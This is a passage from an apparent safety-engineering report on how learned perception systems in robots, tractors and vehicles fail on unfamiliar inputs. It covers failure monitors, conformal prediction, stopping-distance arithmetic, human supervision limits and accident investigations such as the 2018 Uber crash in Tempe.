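The monitor rejected far more images when the researchers degraded them. With mild noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was still right on 68%. With mild frosted-glass blur, it detected only about a fifth of the network's errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good results for safety-critical use. More sophisticated out-of-distribution monitors might do better, since four overall image properties are unlikely to reveal a person in an unusual posture.

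### Predicting missed people directly

If the aim is to catch missed workers, developers can train a monitor on examples of missed people. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for YOLOv8, a widely used detector. Their monitor compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general vision model trained without labels:

1. YOLOv8 processes the image, and the monitor takes its internal features at three scales, for small, medium and large objects.
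2. DINO converts the same image into 768 numbers.
3. The monitor combines the YOLOv8 features with information from DINO and reduces the result to a list of 64 numbers, a. A separate network reduces the DINO features to another list of 64 numbers, b.
4. It calculates the cosine similarity s = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖) and rejects the image if s is too low.

The researchers labelled a training image unsafe if YOLOv8 had missed at least one person in it, and trained the monitor to give unsafe images low similarity scores. Two random lists of 64 numbers usually have a similarity near zero, so the monitor should tend to reject images whose features are unlike those it was trained on.

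YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in everyday photographs. When the monitor's threshold was set to wrongly reject about 5% of safe images, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three OOD scores computed from YOLOv8's features raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. The new monitor had an advantage over the OOD scores because it learned from labelled failures and they did not. But another monitor that learned from the same labels, using only DINO's features, reached just 69.1%.

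The 84.5% figure excludes people in rejected images, whose safety depends on the fallback. One missed person makes a whole image unsafe, so the monitor probably rejects many crowded scenes. On a busy site, it might therefore reject images most often when the most people are nearby.

The gain was much smaller on unfamiliar images. In rain, snow and fog, recall among accepted images rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unusual kinds of image, including bad weather, cartoons and paintings, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and novel images, but its results do not support that figure for novel ones. On sketches, two ordinary OOD scores did better than the new monitor.

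Failure prediction therefore seems most useful for errors that resemble those in the monitor's training data. A developer could add labelled images of kneeling workers whom the detector missed, but could also use those images to improve the detector itself. Running DINO as well as YOLOv8 adds considerable computation, though Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only some of the video frames.

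### Conformal prediction and the assumption behind it

Conformal prediction replaces a single estimate with a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Suppose a loader's software estimates the distance to a person and also gives an uncertainty score u. To get ranges that are right 90% of the time, a developer takes these steps:

1. Collect 99 calibration images that the software was not trained on, with measured distances.
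2. For each image, divide the size of the error by u.
3. Sort the 99 ratios and take the 90th smallest, φ. In general, for N images and a permitted error rate α, this is the ratio ranked (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, report the estimate plus or minus φu.

If φ is 2 and a new image gives an estimate of 5 metres with u = 0.3, the range is 4.4 to 5.6 metres. The guarantee holds because the ratio for a new image from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, however poor the software or its uncertainty score is.

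This argument fails under distribution shift. Suppose every error doubles at dusk while u stays the same. The range then contains the true distance only if the ratio would have been below 1 in daylight. If the ratio was below 1 for 60 of the 99 calibration images, coverage drops to about 60%, and nothing in the output shows the change.

Even without a shift, 90% is only an average over all images, so the ranges could still be wrong for every worker in a rare posture.

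### When OOD detection cannot be learned

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar data alone. To succeed, an algorithm must get ever closer to the best achievable result as the training data grow, whatever unfamiliar data turn up later. They prove that no algorithm can do this for all possible combinations of familiar and unfamiliar data. One reason is that the two can overlap, so that the same image could come from either source. Even without overlap, detection is unlearnable under some conditions.

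Fang and colleagues' proofs that detection is learnable rely on restrictions on the data and the model. For images, detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their theory concerns new classes, such as an animal missing from the training labels, so it does not strictly cover a familiar class in an unfamiliar posture.

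Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results too pessimistic because OOD detection works reasonably well in practice. The strict definition of learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every problem under consideration. If the amount can vary by problem, several of the negative results become positive. Even then, a developer may not know in advance how much data a particular site needs.

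Measuring how well an OOD detector works is also difficult. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that developers can measure a detector's false alarm rate on familiar data, but have no representative sample of the unknown situations it is supposed to catch. They can use test collections to compare detectors, but not to determine what share of unknown situations a detector would catch in real use.

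Simple checks for known causes are easier to quantify. In the paper's example, half of a vehicle's out-of-scope situations occur because it has left Germany, and a location check catches 99% of these, so it catches at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope situations. A light meter on a loader could detect dusk in the same way if someone had already identified dusk as a problem.

### What can follow an alarm

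The mildest response to an alarm is to log it. Developers can review the log later and collect more images of whatever keeps triggering alarms. False alarms disrupt work much less when they are only logged than when each one stops a machine. Hodge and colleagues defend using OOD detection throughout a system's life, including to check whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

A machine can also become more cautious by degrees. The method that Yun and Azizan propose, ATOM-CBF, widens a vehicle's safety margin as its perception becomes less certain. It uses a control barrier function h, which is positive while the vehicle is safe. In their simulations, h was the angle by which the vehicle's heading cleared an obstacle. A safety filter changes the planned command u as little as possible while keeping

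ḣ − ε(c₁ + c₂‖u‖) ≥ −κh

Here ḣ is the estimated rate of change of h. The right-hand side allows h to fall quickly when there is plenty of clearance and more slowly as it approaches zero. The constants c₁ and c₂ convert an error in perception into an error in this calculation, and ε is the assumed size of the perception error:

ε = ‖φU‖

U is the current uncertainty score, and φ contains the largest ratios of error to uncertainty in familiar calibration data, excluding outliers. The method resembles conformal prediction, but Yun and Azizan claim no statistical guarantee because it is meant for shifted data. In one simulation, a typical familiar input gave a margin of about 0.16 metres for the estimated distance. Uncertainty was about 2.5 times as high for unfamiliar obstacles, which raises the margin to about 0.39 metres.

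That simulation used a small racing car with a laser scanner. Its network was trained on small round obstacles and then tested on much larger squares, triangles and stars. The simulation ran each version of the filter 1,000 times.

| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for uncertainty | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF, uncertainty from one network | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
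| ATOM-CBF, uncertainty from five networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The five-network ensemble detected OOD inputs better than the single network, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.956. But its uncertainty rose so steeply for unfamiliar shapes that the car usually stopped and did not restart. There were no collisions, but with the single network the true distance was within the calculated margin only 21% of the time, so the margins usually failed to cover the errors. In another simulation, a four-legged robot trained with a sphere in clear conditions encountered a cube in fog. Collisions fell from 97 in 100 trials to none.

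In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) estimate a set of plausible situations from the camera's output and control the vehicle as if the riskiest one were true. If the car ahead could be anywhere from 5 to 11 metres away, the controller assumes it is 5 metres away. The method prevented safety violations in 33 of 45 simulated driving scenarios where they had previously occurred, and journeys in the corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average. The other 12 violations may have occurred because the estimated set did not contain the true situation.

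Both methods are easier to apply to a badly located obstacle than to a missed one. The car's network always estimated the position of a single stationary obstacle, but a loader's detector may miss a person entirely, leaving no position to put a margin around. The loader could instead slow down whenever uncertainty rises, even when it has detected no one, which would give a worker behind it more time to move away.

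## How does a wrong output become an injury?

A detector's mistake injures someone when the machine needs more room to stop than it has left, and a slower machine needs less room. Often the detector recognises a worker late rather than missing them completely, because the worker fills more of the image as the machine approaches, which tends to raise the detector's score. The score might pass the detection threshold at 20 metres for a standing worker but only at 6 metres for a crouching one.

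### The distance a robot must keep

When a robot works near people without a fence, engineers calculate a protective separation distance, S_p. The robot must slow down or stop before anyone gets closer than this. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots. It is now a binding part of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for installing industrial robots, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026):

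S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, define the terms as follows:

- S_h is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped. If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, so S_h = 1.6(T_r + T_s), where T_r is the reaction time and T_s the stopping time.
- S_r is how far the robot moves during the reaction time.
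- S_s is how far it moves while stopping.
- C is the intrusion distance, which is how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The distance can be very short if a robot arm reacts quickly. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) describes an arm that moves at up to 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100. Movement accounts for about 0.24 metres of the distance. But the 4 milliseconds cover only the arm's controller, and a learned person detector takes longer.

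*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) measured this delay by flashing a light bulb and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The delay included the time needed to capture the image, run the network, locate the body in three dimensions and change the robot's speed. It was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because most of the steps then had to run twice. For the arm in the example, an extra 100 milliseconds of delay would add 0.16 metres for the person's movement and 0.5 metres for the arm's, nearly quadrupling the distance.

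No term accounts for the chance that the detector misses the person altogether, since Z_d covers only errors in a measured position. External sensing systems usually supply the person's position, as Marvel and Norcross describe in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, and the calculation is valid only if those systems detect everyone.

### A tractor and a crouching worker

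ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, but the same arithmetic applies to a tractor. Suppose an autonomous tractor takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². The stopping-distance formula used earlier for the warehouse robot gives a stopping distance of 5.25 metres from 3 m/s and 11.25 metres from 5 m/s.

If the detector first recognises a crouching worker at 6 metres, the slower tractor stops with 0.75 metres to spare. The faster tractor travels 5 metres before its brakes act. Over the last metre it slows only to √(25 − 2 × 2 × 1) ≈ 4.6 m/s, so it hits the worker at more than 90% of its original speed. If the detector recognised the worker at 10 metres, the faster tractor would still hit them, but at 2.2 m/s.

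A worker walking towards the machine needs even more room. The table leaves out C, Z_d and Z_r, which depend on the sensors.

| Part of the distance | Robot arm at 5 m/s | Tractor at 3 m/s | Tractor at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's travel while reacting | 0.02 m | 3.00 m | 5.00 m |
| Machine's travel while braking | 0.05 m | 2.25 m | 6.25 m |
| Total if the worker stays still | 0.07 m | 5.25 m | 11.25 m |
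| Worker's approach at 1.6 m/s | 0.17 m | 4.00 m | 5.60 m |
| Total if the worker walks towards the machine | 0.24 m | 9.25 m | 16.85 m |

A farmer can also turn the calculation round and ask how fast the tractor may drive. For a stationary worker recognised at distance D, the limit is

v = −bτ + √(b²τ² + 2bD)

where τ is the reaction time and b the deceleration. With D at 6 metres, this gives 3.3 m/s. If mud halves the deceleration, the limit falls to 2.6 m/s, and even the slower tractor would hit the worker. The right value of D is the distance at which the detector recognises people who are crouching or half-hidden in that crop. A figure measured with standing people in an open yard would permit too high a speed.

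### Struck, caught or hit by a load

The most familiar forms of harm are being struck and being caught between objects. In US construction, 3,645 workers died between 2009 and 2018 after equipment or vehicles struck or caught them, about 41% of all deaths in the industry, according to *Single-Shot Visual Relationship Detection for the Accurate Identification of Contact-Driven Hazards* (2024). The count does not separate machines that use machine learning from those that don't.

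Robot engineers distinguish transient from quasi-static contact because the body reacts differently to each. In transient contact, the body part that the robot hits can recoil. In quasi-static contact, something behind the body part stops it from recoiling, and the force lasts as long as the machine pushes. A policy that repeats the same push when nothing moves is particularly dangerous in this case. ISO 10218-2 lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, and a light robot arm can stay within them by moving slowly. A wheel loader is far too heavy for its designers to rely on such limits.

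A dropped load can injure someone the machine never touches. If a gripper's policy wrongly estimates the weight or surface of an unfamiliar object, the gripper may drop it. A gripper that needs power to hold on may also drop its load when an emergency stop cuts the power.

A robot can also injure a worker without touching them. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light at night. The light kills mildew but damages human eyes, and the robot's bumpers do not protect against it. In the riskiest scenario, a worker approaches from the side as the robot changes rows, and the robot detects the worker only within 3.6 metres, too late to switch off the lamp.

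### Machines that cannot safely switch off

Cutting the power reliably makes most factory machines safe, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting it can make the robot fall on someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". Stopping too abruptly can also knock the robot off balance. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still.

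The Siemens researchers built a test cell with a humanoid, a light curtain across the open side and a wireless link to the robot. Electronics and communication took up to about 0.12 seconds, and the robot needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to reach a balanced stand, so they put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. The system allows the wireless link 0.19 seconds before treating it as lost, and a delay that long would bring the total to nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds, more than the width of the 3 by 1.5 metre cell. The robot may also be walking towards that person.

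Ding and colleagues interrupted the communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand every time. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to establish a very low failure rate. A conventional emergency stop that cuts the power has a calculated rate of about one dangerous failure in 136 million hours. No one has established such a figure for the humanoid's balancing controller.

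Some balancing controllers are learned policies too, so an oily floor unlike anything in training could both make the robot slip and prevent the controlled stop that should follow.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collected 126 hazardous events involving humanoid robots from research papers, demonstration reports and online videos. Falls onto a person were the most common type, at 14%, followed by strikes from the arm or torso, at 12%. Mishaps while stopping or restarting made up 5%. These shares partly reflect what people choose to film and publish, so they are not injury rates.

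### When a worker relies on an alarm

A learned warning system cannot stop a machine, so its protection depends on what the worker does. Its failure to warn of a danger is most harmful when the worker has stopped checking for that danger in other ways.

Suppose a worker who looks before crossing a haul road still overlooks an approaching truck in 5% of dangerous crossings. An alarm then warns of 85% of them, roughly the recall of the crane-load software described earlier. If the worker keeps looking and the two kinds of mistake are independent, both fail in only 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75% of dangerous crossings. If the worker comes to trust the alarm and looks only half the time, the figure is

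0.15 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 7.9%

The worker is now in more danger with the alarm than without it. Given these habits, the alarm would have to catch more than about 90% of dangerous crossings to make the worker safer. To tell whether it makes the road safer, its developers need to know both its recall and how people behave once they have it.

A gas monitor that uses machine learning to identify gases from the combined readings of several sensors could classify an unfamiliar mixture as clean air. A worker may have no other way to notice the danger, since some gases, such as carbon monoxide, have no smell. A separate sensor with a fixed alarm limit does not depend on training data, although it can still drift or break.

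Software that checks protective equipment can mislead a supervisor as well as the person wearing it. If software linked to a camera at the gate passes a safety harness because the straps look right, it's possible that nobody will check that the worker has clipped the harness to an anchor.

### Barriers that do not need to recognise a person

Several older safeguards work without identifying a person, so an unusual posture affects them less. Jansen and colleagues follow the order of measures in Dutch safety law, which is to eliminate or isolate the hazard first, then shield groups of workers, then protect individuals, with personal protective equipment last.

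Fences and exclusion zones keep people away from the machine only if somebody maintains them. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a hypothetical operating domain for a tractor. The domain excludes visibility below 50 metres, because nobody could guarantee safe operation, and people at least two metres tall, because the software might mistake them for trees. The height limit protects a tall picker only if someone enforces it at the field gate.

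A bumper starts to stop the machine when the bumper touches something, so its padding has to compress by the machine's whole stopping distance. With 0.2 metres of padding, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the bumper works only up to about 0.7 m/s, which is slower than walking pace.

A safety-rated laser scanner acts earlier. It sweeps a beam across a flat area, measures the distance to whatever reflects it, and stops the machine if anything is inside a protected zone. It detects a worker, standing or kneeling, if any part of the body crosses the beam. However, the length of the zone limits the machine's speed. If the zone extends 4 metres ahead, the tractor in the earlier example can drive no faster than about 2.5 m/s.

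A machine can also miss a worker because of where its sensors are placed. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an autonomous tractor with blind spots at its sides and rear, and under its forward sensors. Another system's software searched lidar data for points that stood out from their neighbours. It detected upright people, but it is unclear whether it would have detected someone who had fallen or was tying a shoelace. Even a system that needs no training can miss someone who is crouching or lying down if its beam or the rules for interpreting its data were designed around standing people.

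### Needless stops and what crews do about them

Outdoors, tall weeds, raindrops and dust also reflect the scanner's beam, and a branch in the protected zone stops the machine just as a leg would. Engineers can set the machine to stop only when the scanner detects something in several successive sweeps. This filters out many raindrops, which rarely reflect the beam from the same place twice, but a branch or a dust cloud stays in view and still stops the machine. Waiting an extra 0.2 seconds also means that a tractor moving at 3 m/s travels another 0.6 metres before it begins to stop.

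If a tractor stops ten times an hour and each restart takes two minutes, the crew loses a third of its working time. The crew then has a strong reason to shrink the protected zone, cover the sensor, restart without looking or drive the machine by hand. Bypassing safeguards is a known problem in factories too, and ISO 10218-2:2025 includes guidance on preventing it at stations where workers load parts by hand. The rate of needless stops is part of a barrier's safety because workers lose its protection when they bypass it.

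Machine learning could reduce these stops by distinguishing people from everything else. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a design in which a robot arm stops for people but keeps working when a driverless vehicle passes. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a shorter separation distance for objects that are not human. Their thermal cameras could detect a person up to 4 metres away, but clothing, helmets and masks weaken the heat signal. The construction study also proposes software that would judge from an image whether a worker and a robot are working together, and raise no alarm if they are.

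All of these designs let a learned system cancel a stop. If it mistakes a heavily dressed worker for a vehicle, or a passer-by for the robot's co-worker, it removes protection that a simpler sensor would have provided. The safer arrangement lets the learned detector slow the machine at long range, while the scanner can always stop it at short range. This does not solve the problem of weeds, so a farm may still have to cut them or accept a lower speed.

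Adding more safety layers helps less than it appears to if they fail for the same reason. Adam and colleagues assume in their model of the strawberry robot that a very good detector finds 99% of people more than 7 metres away and 99% of those between 3 and 7 metres. If the misses are independent and the detector gets one chance in each zone, the probability that it misses a person in both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the same unfamiliar posture causes the misses in both zones, the probability is 1 in 100. A bumper or scanner is a valuable backup to a camera largely because it fails for different reasons.

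### Trust, and the worker beside the machine

Workers adjust their behavior around a machine to what they think it can do. Jansen and colleagues note that people attribute human qualities to robots because of how they look and behave. If a loader has stopped for a worker fifty times, but always when the worker was standing, those stops are little evidence of what it will do when the worker kneels. The belief that the robot can see them may still seem reasonable to the worker.

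Too little trust also causes problems, because workers may refuse to use a machine that would have made the job safer. Jansen and colleagues identify feedback about a robot's status and intentions as one factor in how well people work with it. A loader could, for example, show a light whenever its detector has found someone. A worker who steps into view and sees no light would know that the detector had missed them and that they should keep away. The light would be less useful to a worker kneeling with their back to the machine.

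### Can a supervisor catch the mistake?

People are poor at watching for rare events. In an experiment described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) had men watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in equal steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

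Failures are harder to notice when automation is reliable. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a simulated flying task in which an automatic system dealt with engine faults but sometimes failed. People who also had other tasks noticed only about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when it kept changing. People with nothing else to do noticed nearly all of them. The system failed many times an hour, whereas someone supervising a good loader might wait months for a failure.

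After noticing a problem, a supervisor still needs time to take control. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control of an automated car. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. In 2.7 seconds, a tractor moving at 3 m/s travels 8.1 metres, and it needs another 2.25 metres to brake. A supervisor who first notices the problem when the crouching worker is 6 metres away is therefore too late. Humanoids may allow even less time, since two or more warning signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds in about 73% of the events that Wen studied.

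Human supervision is much easier to justify when the supervisor has time to think. A person can usually tell a worker from a clump of weeds in an image where the machine cannot. One of the orchard systems in the kiwifruit review calculates a safe speed, and a remote operator has to intervene if that speed falls to zero. Because the machine has already stopped, the operator can look carefully before letting it continue. Supervisors can also take a machine out of service when dusk or fog arrives, and they have minutes rather than seconds to make that decision.

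Even this slower kind of supervision becomes less reliable if most stops are needless. An operator who has approved 200 restarts after the machine stopped for weeds may approve the next one just as quickly when there is a person in the weeds. The operator also needs a camera view that covers the machine's blind spots, since the person who caused the stop may by then be crouching beside a wheel.

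## Have workers been hurt by machines that met unfamiliar situations?

Robots have killed and injured many workers, but the main injury counts do not show that unfamiliar inputs caused any of these accidents. In most of the well-described cases, a machine moved while someone was repairing it or clearing a jam. An unfamiliar input is a plausible cause of a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2018, which US investigators examined closely. The counts come mostly from factories and mostly end by 2020, so they reveal little about newer machines on building sites, on farms and in mines.

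### What would prove the cause

An investigator must know that a machine had a learned component before attributing an accident to an out-of-distribution failure. They also need logs showing that this component gave a wrong output at the time, and they must know enough about the training data to tell that the situation was rare or missing there.

Suppose the wheel loader hits the worker kneeling behind it at dusk. If the log contains a candidate box around the worker with a score of 0.38, just below the threshold, the investigator knows that the detector failed, not the brakes. If only 2 of the 20,000 people in the training images knelt in poor light, unfamiliarity is a likely reason. If 2,000 did, the investigator should look for another explanation, such as a dirty lens or a flaw in the network. As a further test, the investigator can edit the recorded images so that the worker is standing,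 change nothing else, and run the detector again.

All of this evidence together establishes that an unfamiliar situation caused the accident. That cause is plausible if the logs show a wrong output from a learned component but the training data are unknown. It is ruled out if something else fully explains the accident, such as a colleague restarting a machine with someone inside.

An unusual scene is weak evidence that unfamiliarity caused an accident. A driverless car that drives into road works may have misinterpreted an unfamiliar layout, but it may also have had a faulty sensor or a badly chosen braking rule. Investigators need evidence to distinguish between these causes, whether the machine is a car, a haul truck, a tractor or a humanoid robot.

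### Jams, repairs and restarts

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths in a federal census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The records describe the maintenance task in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Most of the robots appeared to be traditional industrial ones, and 34 were stationary.

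The total depends on the counting method. NIOSH, the US occupational safety institute where Layne works, earlier reported 61 robot-related deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. Different definitions of a robot may explain the gap.

Researchers still cited the count of 41 in 2026, and the newer figures are for injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. About a fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while lifting robot parts. They also cite a count of 77 robot-related incidents with severe injuries across the United States from 2015 to 2022.

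South Korean records show a similar pattern to the US deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analysed 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% during operation. The accidents during operation mostly involved abnormal tasks, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. All but 14 of the 369 accidents were in manufacturing.

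The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, includes summaries from the US workplace safety regulator. The register's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 case in which a worker adjusted a sensor in a robot cell, asked the operator to restart the equipment and watched two full cycles. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and its arm came down and killed the worker. In 2024, a machine operator at a cheese factory died in a machine that stacks boxes on pallets. According to the register's *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine*, the employer thought the operator might have gone in to straighten a crooked box.

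Recent deaths can also be explained without machine learning. In April 2025, a technician in New Zealand was troubleshooting a machine that pulls pelts off sheep carcasses when its carriage crushed him. In its summary, the regulator identified an incorrectly configured hydraulic valve as a major factor, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Scott Technology admits failings over Dunedin dad’s death in meat processing machine* (2026).

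The same month, a robot arm killed a mechanic at a Stellantis engine plant in Michigan. In a lawsuit described in Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, his widow mainly alleges that someone had electronically bypassed a safety mechanism. The machine's supplier blames unsafe working procedures at the plant.

In September 2026, a contractor's employee died after an accident at a South Korean food factory. *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) reports that staff stopped a robotic pallet loader to fix a fault, told everyone to leave, and then restarted it without noticing that he was still inside. The investigation is still open, but a good person detector might have prevented his death.

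Several of these accidents began when something unusual, such as a jam or a crooked box, brought a person within the machine's reach. A robot that uses machine learning could create the same danger even when it correctly stops in an unfamiliar situation, because someone may have to go in and fix the problem. People will have to go in more often if the robot stops more often, so restarting safely matters as much as stopping safely.

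Accidents with mobile machines are harder to classify. In 2021, an automated guided vehicle broke the leg of a worker who was servicing another vehicle, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*. The vehicle may have failed to detect him, or it may have had no sensor covering that area. The summary does not describe the control software, so we cannot tell whether an unfamiliar situation contributed to the accident.

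### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's logs. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

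| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
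| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Several design choices made the classification errors more dangerous. Whenever the software changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It assumed anything classified as "other" was stationary. It predicted the paths of vehicles and bicycles partly from an assumed goal, such as following their lane.

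The software assumed no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone would cross there, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and could observe their movement.

A correct prediction would have left enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. The software capped braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. The car would have covered about 26 metres in that time, slowing to 15 m/s, and another 16 metres before stopping, for a total of 42 metres.

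The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within its braking limit. It then suppressed emergency braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms, and gave the operator no alert during that second. After the delay, it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision.

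The NTSB's findings do not establish what the training data contained, so it is unclear whether the situation was out-of-distribution. The changing classifications would fit a training set with few people pushing bicycles at night, but a network can also misclassify something familiar.

Uber was familiar with people crossing away from a crosswalk. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed this way. The car's operating domain also included night driving. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a foreseeable risk. An out-of-distribution failure in the classifier remains plausible, but the rules for predicting paths and braking were at least as important.

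Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's movement history after reclassifying it. Fortune (2019) reported that the company told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own assessment, but it supports the view that engineers could have prevented the failure.

The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was also a worker involved in the accident. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

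They also blamed Uber for poor oversight and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to reliable automation. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The operator was unhurt, so this is not a case of a learned system injuring a worker, but it shows how a company can make one worker the main safeguard against a failure when the system gives only 0.2 seconds of warning before impact.

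| Accident | Main evidence | Was unfamiliarity the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Arizona, 2018 | Logs show wrong classifications, but the training data are unknown | Plausible |
| Robot cell, United States, 2018 | A worker entered during a cycle after a requested restart | Ruled out |
| Pelt-pulling machine, New Zealand, 2025 | Wrongly configured hydraulic valve | Ruled out |
| Stellantis plant, Michigan, 2025 | Disputed claim of a bypassed safety mechanism | Probably ruled out |
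| Food factory, South Korea, 2026 | Restart with a worker inside, still under investigation | Probably ruled out |
| Guided vehicle, United States, 2021 | No description of the control software | Unknown |

### What the 2026 review found

On 2 November 2026, Schulte, Kander and colleagues, including several NIOSH researchers, published *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a broad review of the hazards of artificial intelligence to workers. They started with 25,925 search results and included 216 sources. Only 27 of these dealt with physical trauma, and 11 of the 27 were primary research, while 120 sources dealt with job loss and disruption of the labour market.

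Most of the eleven primary studies in the review were cross-sectional, meaning that they compared people or places at a single time, and the number of studies is not a count of documented accidents. Schulte and colleagues describe much of the wider literature as speculative or based on inference, and call the hazards "potential" for that reason.

The review mentions the danger of inputs that differ from the training data, but it cites another publication's assessment, not an accident. Its sources on physical hazards also include the 2018 TNO report on cobots and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, both of which made forecasts. More papers can repeat the same warning without adding new cases. Few workers have had long exposure to these systems, so the small number of studies does not show that the danger is small.

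### The correlation of 0.717

Schulte and colleagues also cite a correlation of 0.717 between the use of AI by businesses and workplace accident rates in European Union countries. It comes from Verdes, Mironescu and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict Management in Organizations Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, who compared 27 countries in 2021. The figure is a rank correlation, which measures whether countries that rank high on one list also rank high on the other:

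ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of countries and d is the difference between a country's two ranks. The published data give Σd² = 926, so ρ = 1 − 5,556/19,656 ≈ 0.717. The calculation is correct, but the accident figures are not comparable enough to support a causal conclusion.

Recorded accidents ranged from 36 per 100,000 workers in Romania to 3,053 in Denmark. Differences in how often employers report accidents are a much better explanation for this 85-fold gap than differences in danger, which are very unlikely to be that large. Richer countries may both report more accidents and adopt AI earlier.

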